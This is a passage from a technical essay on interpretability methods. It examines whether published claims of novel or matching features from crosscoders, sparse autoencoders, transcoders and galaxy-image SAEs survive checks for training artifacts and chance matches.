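The opposite error is worse if the auditor wants to show that adding method A has made the audit more thorough. If method B had already found most of method A's supposedly new features, the audit covers less than it appears to, and people may trust the model more than they should. In this case, an undetermined feature should not count towards the added coverage.

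## Have published claims of new or distinct features held up?

Papers that claim new or matching features rarely report all of these tests, but some report enough to check their claims. In the four cases below, chance matches caused little error. The larger errors came from how the researchers trained their dictionaries and what they chose to measure.

### Latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model

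A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version gives each latent one decoder direction per model. If a latent's direction in the base model has almost no length, the obvious conclusion is that chat training introduced the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested that conclusion with a crosscoder of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The standard score compares the two lengths:

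Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

Δ is 1 if only the chat model has a direction for the latent and 0.5 if the two models' directions are equally long. A latent counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Each latent comes with its own counterpart, so the comparison involves no search whose result a larger candidate set could inflate. By this criterion, 3,176 latents were chat-only.

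The problem was the L1 penalty used in training, which multiplies each latent's firing strength by the sum of the two lengths. This penalty can make shared concepts look chat-only in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.25 to the base model's, and training minimises half the squared error plus 0.3 times the size of each reconstructed contribution. The best reconstruction in each model is the true contribution minus 0.3, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so Δ is 1 and the base model's 0.25 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

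In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with different latents from those it uses for the chat model. A shared latent that fires at strength 1, with a direction of length 1 for each model, incurs a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that both fire at strength 1, with one direction of length 1 each, incur the same total penalty. Training may therefore settle on either solution, and the second makes one shared concept look like two model-specific ones.

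Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Chance can't explain them, since if the directions were random, the highest cosine among all 4.6 million possible pairs would be only about 0.11 in 2,304 dimensions. But in about 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may sometimes use the same direction for different purposes.

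To check every chat-only latent, they developed a method called latent scaling. It finds the multiplier β that makes the latent's chat contribution the best predictor of the base model's activations h_base:

β_base = Σ f(x)·(d_chat · h_base(x)) / Σ f(x)²·‖d_chat‖².

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the ratio β_base/β_chat shows how strongly the concept is present in the base model relative to the chat model. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens. If the concept is present at equal strength on all 100 in the chat model but on only 40 in the base model, the ratio is 0.4. To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, where a shrunken concept would remain, and on its reconstructions, where a decoupled one would appear.

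They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and does not penalise length. A shared latent takes up one of the limited places and a decoupled pair takes two, so training favours the shared latent. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: specific to the finetuned model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: specific | Of these, false |
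|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Lindsey and colleagues used the same L1 penalty, so their count of several thousand latents specific to the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet is probably too high as well. The share of latents wrongly counted as specific varies too much between models to be used to correct their figure.

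The results also depend on the cut-off for the ratios. This table shows how many latents in the Gemma chat comparison had both ratios below each cut-off.

| Cut-off | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

BatchTopK does better at each cut-off, but the number of chat-specific latents could be 300 or 2,000 depending on the cut-off. The length criterion picked out only 134, so it seems to miss many of them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that BatchTopK has its own bias. Unlike the old method, which produced false novelty, it may produce false matches, because it favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one.

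The best evidence that latent scaling measures something real comes from an intervention. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half, but ranking the latents by latent scaling instead identified the ones that closed more of the gap.

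Some of the surviving latents fire when a user states something false or asks the model about its own feelings. It is still unclear whether chat training created these concepts or made the model use old ones in new places, because a crosscoder can't distinguish the two.

A stricter test would include a confidence interval for each ratio and compare the counts with those from a suitable null. For example, researchers could train the base model a little further on ordinary web text, then train a crosscoder on the original and further-trained models. The number of "new" latents in that crosscoder would indicate how many to expect without chat training.

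### Latents missing from a smaller SAE

Leask and colleagues claimed that larger SAEs contain latents for information that smaller ones lack. Their evidence is the stitching test, which is also the basis for the cosine threshold of 0.7. The test adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction error falls.

The closest counterpart in the smaller SAE to the "make sure" latent had a cosine of 0.352 with it, almost the same as in the running example. The best match among 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would exceed about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so a test for a match would have rejected the null hypothesis. But the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, so a researcher would have been wrong to take that rejection as proof that the smaller SAE had the feature.

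The stitching test has an implicit margin. Let v be the latent's contribution to the activations on some input and r the part of the activations that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

‖v‖² − 2 v·r.

The error summed over a text falls only if more than half of the latent's contribution is missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction. This is the same as applying latent scaling to the smaller SAE's errors with a cut-off of 0.5 for β.

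Adding an unrelated latent raises the error because it adds noise, and adding a redundant one usually raises it by counting the same feature twice. The error fell for nearly all latents with a best cosine of 0.7 or lower, which is good evidence that most of them added something.

Shrinkage can also produce false positives in this test. Suppose both SAEs have a latent for the same feature, which contributes 0.8 to the activations, and a penalty on firing strength reduces each reconstruction by 0.3. The smaller SAE reconstructs 0.5, leaving an error of 0.3. Adding the other SAE's latent brings the total to 1.0 and lowers the error to 0.2, even though that latent is an exact duplicate. Shrinkage could explain some of the 281 latents that reduced the error despite a best cosine above 0.7, although others may be parts of a split feature. Requiring both a low cosine and a lower error would rule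 out such duplicates.

Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 909 (59%) reduced the error when stitched into the smaller one. The difference in size may not explain this, because two SAEs of the same size also learn different latents. The natural control is to stitch latents from one 768-latent SAE into another trained from a different seed. If, say, 40% of those reduced the error, much of the 59% would reflect ordinary variation between runs. Stitching the "make sure" latent into several small SAEs would show whether they usually lack it or only this one did.

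Counting whether the error rose or fell also ignores how much it changed. A stricter test would measure the share of each latent's contribution that is missing, with a confidence interval computed on new text. The comparison of errors for "make sure" comes closer to this. In that comparison, the larger SAE still had about half of the smaller one's excess error, so a good deal remained unexplained even with the latent.

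### Transcoder latents that turn out to be neurons

Transcoders are supposed to find features that individual MLP neurons don't represent cleanly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) claims that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Because this is a claim of a match, the error to guard against is a false match.

In the models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input, taken along a "gate" direction and an "up" direction. When a neuron fires strongly, it responds mainly to the sum of the two directions if its output is positive and to their difference if it is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two candidates, which gives 20,480 candidates for a layer of Gemma 3 4B. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above a threshold with the corresponding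 directions of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.7 for most results and 0.6 for some. In plots of the two cosines, neuron features usually form a separate cluster, but its lower edge varies between 0.6 and 0.9 across transcoders.

In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up between 4% and 31% of the latents in the later half of each model, using a threshold of 0.7. Neuron features fire much more often than other latents, so they accounted for more than half of all firings in those layers in seven of the transcoders and at least 14% in the other six.

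In a separate experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The second and third columns show the share of neurons whose output direction matches some latent's decoder direction. The last three columns count latents, with a match requiring both the encoder and decoder cosine similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Width | Neurons matched at 0.7 | Neurons matched at 0.9 | Latents that recur with another seed | Latents that match a neuron | Latents that do both |
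|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 56% | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 87% | 72% | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 90% | 78% | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 93% | 86% | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 93% | 85% | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 78% to 93%, although a larger search gives each neuron more latents to match. The appendices give chance levels for other measurements but not for the cosines with neurons. In 2,560 dimensions, a neuron's best cosine with unrelated latents would typically rise only from 0.09 to 0.11 over this range of widths. Reaching 0.7 by chance would require all the directions to lie within about 40 dimensions.

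The results are also evidence against search inflation. The matched share stops rising at 256,000 latents, even though the widest transcoder has about 3.5 times as many latents that fire. The rise is also largest at the strictest threshold (30 percentage points at 0.9, compared with 11 at 0.5), whereas luck would mostly add weak matches. The wider transcoders therefore seem to have learned copies of more neurons.

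A stronger objection is that the 93% comes from decoder directions alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski also took pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8 and tested whether the neuron's activation predicted when the latent fired. The table shows their results converted to AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent fires than on a random token where it doesn't. A predictor no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

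| Encoder cosine | Pairs | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.50 | 29 | 0.61 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.70–0.85 | 35 | 0.98 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 119 | 1.00 |

A decoder match is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a neuron unless the encoder matches too. When both matches are strong, the neuron's activation predicts the latent's firing almost perfectly, which justifies the stricter definition that requires both. The latent and neuron are still not identical, because the latent typically fires about a third as often.

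Shabalin and Piotrowski also claim that the latents a transcoder reliably learns are mostly neuron features. In the table of widths, about 90% of neuron features recur with another seed, compared with about 9% of other latents in the narrowest transcoder and 1% in the widest. But neuron features make up 78% of the recurring latents at the smallest width and only 48% at the largest. The claim clearly fails for another architecture, JumpReLU. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 JumpReLU latents recur, and only 13,000 of them are neuron features. The paper doesn't explain the other 54,000 or so, which could be the kind of feature that researchers train transcoders to find.

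Many of the TopK latents that match no neuron may be leftovers from the start of training. Their encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, which is very high in 2,560 dimensions, compared with about zero for neuron features. A researcher who found no neuron similar to such a latent might mistake it for a feature that neurons lack, when much of its direction comes from its random starting values.

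The share of latents that align with neurons depends on where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, the share of latents with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%. The decoders started at zero, so they had to learn their alignment, whereas the encoder figure could simply reflect how little the encoders moved. Training reached the same loss either way, so the loss is not enough to determine how many of the layer's features are neurons.

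Some transcoder latents do seem to add something beyond single neurons. In 1,500 tests with common two-word phrases, the Gemma latent that best detected a phrase had that phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Two other latents fired only on the word "red", while the nearest neuron also fired on words such as "transparent". Their decoders had cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.58 with that neuron, and 0.85 and 0.78 with a weighted sum of four neurons. So part of what looks new relative to single neurons is a combination of a few of them.

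Latents that match neurons less closely may still matter, judging by an experiment on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Of 87 latents involved in addition, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Ablating the 63 reduced accuracy from 94% to 75%, and ablating the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the 24 as artifacts of training. But ablating all 87 reduced accuracy to 31%, so the 24 apparently matter once the 63 are gone.

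A match with a neuron is more informative because, as Shone and Dunlap found, a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The set of candidate neurons also stays the same when the dictionary's seed or width changes. A stricter matching test would repeat the search with neurons from a different layer. Those neurons have the same number of dimensions and are probably similarly crowded, so the number of matches would show how many to expect when features aren't copies of neurons.

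### Galaxy features outside the human labels

The last case concerns features that are new relative to human labels. In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers classify pictures of galaxies by answering questions. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, trained SAEs on two networks that process images from the Euclid space telescope: Zoobot, which learned from the volunteers' answers, and a masked autoencoder, which learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. They report that the SAEs found features that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, such as dust lanes in galaxies seen edge-on.

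They scored each feature by its highest absolute rank correlation with any of 46 Galaxy Zoo classes, and compared SAE latents with principal components. To allow for the search, they estimated the best correlation expected by chance as

√(2 log(2c) / (n − 1)),

where c is the number of classes and n the number of images. The factor of 2 inside the logarithm is there because a strong negative correlation also counts. They had 2,378 images for Zoobot and 76,061 for the masked autoencoder.

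| Average best correlation | Zoobot | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 principal components | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 64 most active SAE latents | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Chance level in the paper | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| Same formula with natural logarithms | 0.062 | 0.011 |
| Exact average for 46 independent classes | 0.051 | 0.009 |

The formula requires natural logarithms, but the published values match base-10 logarithms, so they are about a third lower than the formula gives. The formula itself slightly overestimates the chance level for so few candidates. Neither error matters here, because the real correlations are several times any of these chance levels. Understating the chance level would in any case make features look more closely related to the labels, not newer.

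The correlations support the claim that SAE latents reflect meaningful properties of the images, but not the claim that the latents are new. In the masked autoencoder, most of the strongest correlations were with classes for image problems such as saturated stars. For Zoobot, the first five principal components matched the labels better (0.62) than the five most active latents did (0.40). Using one score for both claims is also a problem, because a high correlation is treated as a sign that a feature is meaningful and a low one as a possible sign that it is new, so almost any result would look favourable.

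Wu and Walmsley added a regression test of novelty, which predicts each latent from all 46 classes together and measures R², the share of the latent's variation that the labels explain. This improves on the best single correlation because a combination of labels can count as a match. A low R² may suggest a new feature, though they caution that the latent could instead mix several unrelated concepts.

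R² can also be low when the labels completely determine the latent. Suppose two independent properties each occur in 10% of galaxies, and a latent fires only when both are present. The two labels together predict the latent perfectly, but a linear regression on them explains only 18% of its variation. Disagreement among volunteers lowers R² further. A latent that responded only to noise would have an R² near zero and so would look entirely new.

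A stricter test would use a model that can combine labels nonlinearly and measure its accuracy on new images. To show that the feature is real, it would also check that the feature recurs with other seeds and that people can recognise it. For the dust lanes, astronomers could label new images without knowing which ones activate the latent. If their labels predict its activity much better than the Galaxy Zoo classes do, the claim would be well supported. Shuffling the images would give a more accurate estimate of chance performance than the formula, since the classes aren't independent.

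### Errors from training and errors from the search

| Case | Main weakness | Where it comes from | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoders | Shared concepts look chat-only | Training objective | Latent scaling |
| Stitching | Weak features can look missing | Training objective, if it penalises firing strength | Cosine and reconstruction error together |
| Transcoders | Random starting directions look like features that neurons lack | Starting weights | Retraining with another seed |
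| Galaxy images | Chance level too low | Correction for the search | Shuffling the images |

A permutation test would detect only the last of these. It shuffles inputs while keeping the trained dictionaries fixed, so a decoder direction that training has reduced to zero stays at zero in every shuffle. Random rotations of the directions have the same limitation. Collecting more text wouldn't help, because the same latent would look chat-only in every sample.

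To detect such an error, researchers need a null model that includes training the dictionary. They can retrain the dictionary on two models that don't differ in the relevant way, or on artificial data with known features, and count the false discoveries. This takes far more computing power than shuffling stored activations. A check for a specific fault, such as latent scaling, takes less computing power than retraining, but researchers must already suspect that fault.

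The search caused few problems in these cases because the directions had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, or because there were few candidates and many images. It was a much bigger problem in Patil and colleagues' physics networks, where even the comparison networks produced high correlations. Settings like that one require a correction for the search, but a match or novelty claim that survives the correction can still be an artifact of how the dictionary was trained.
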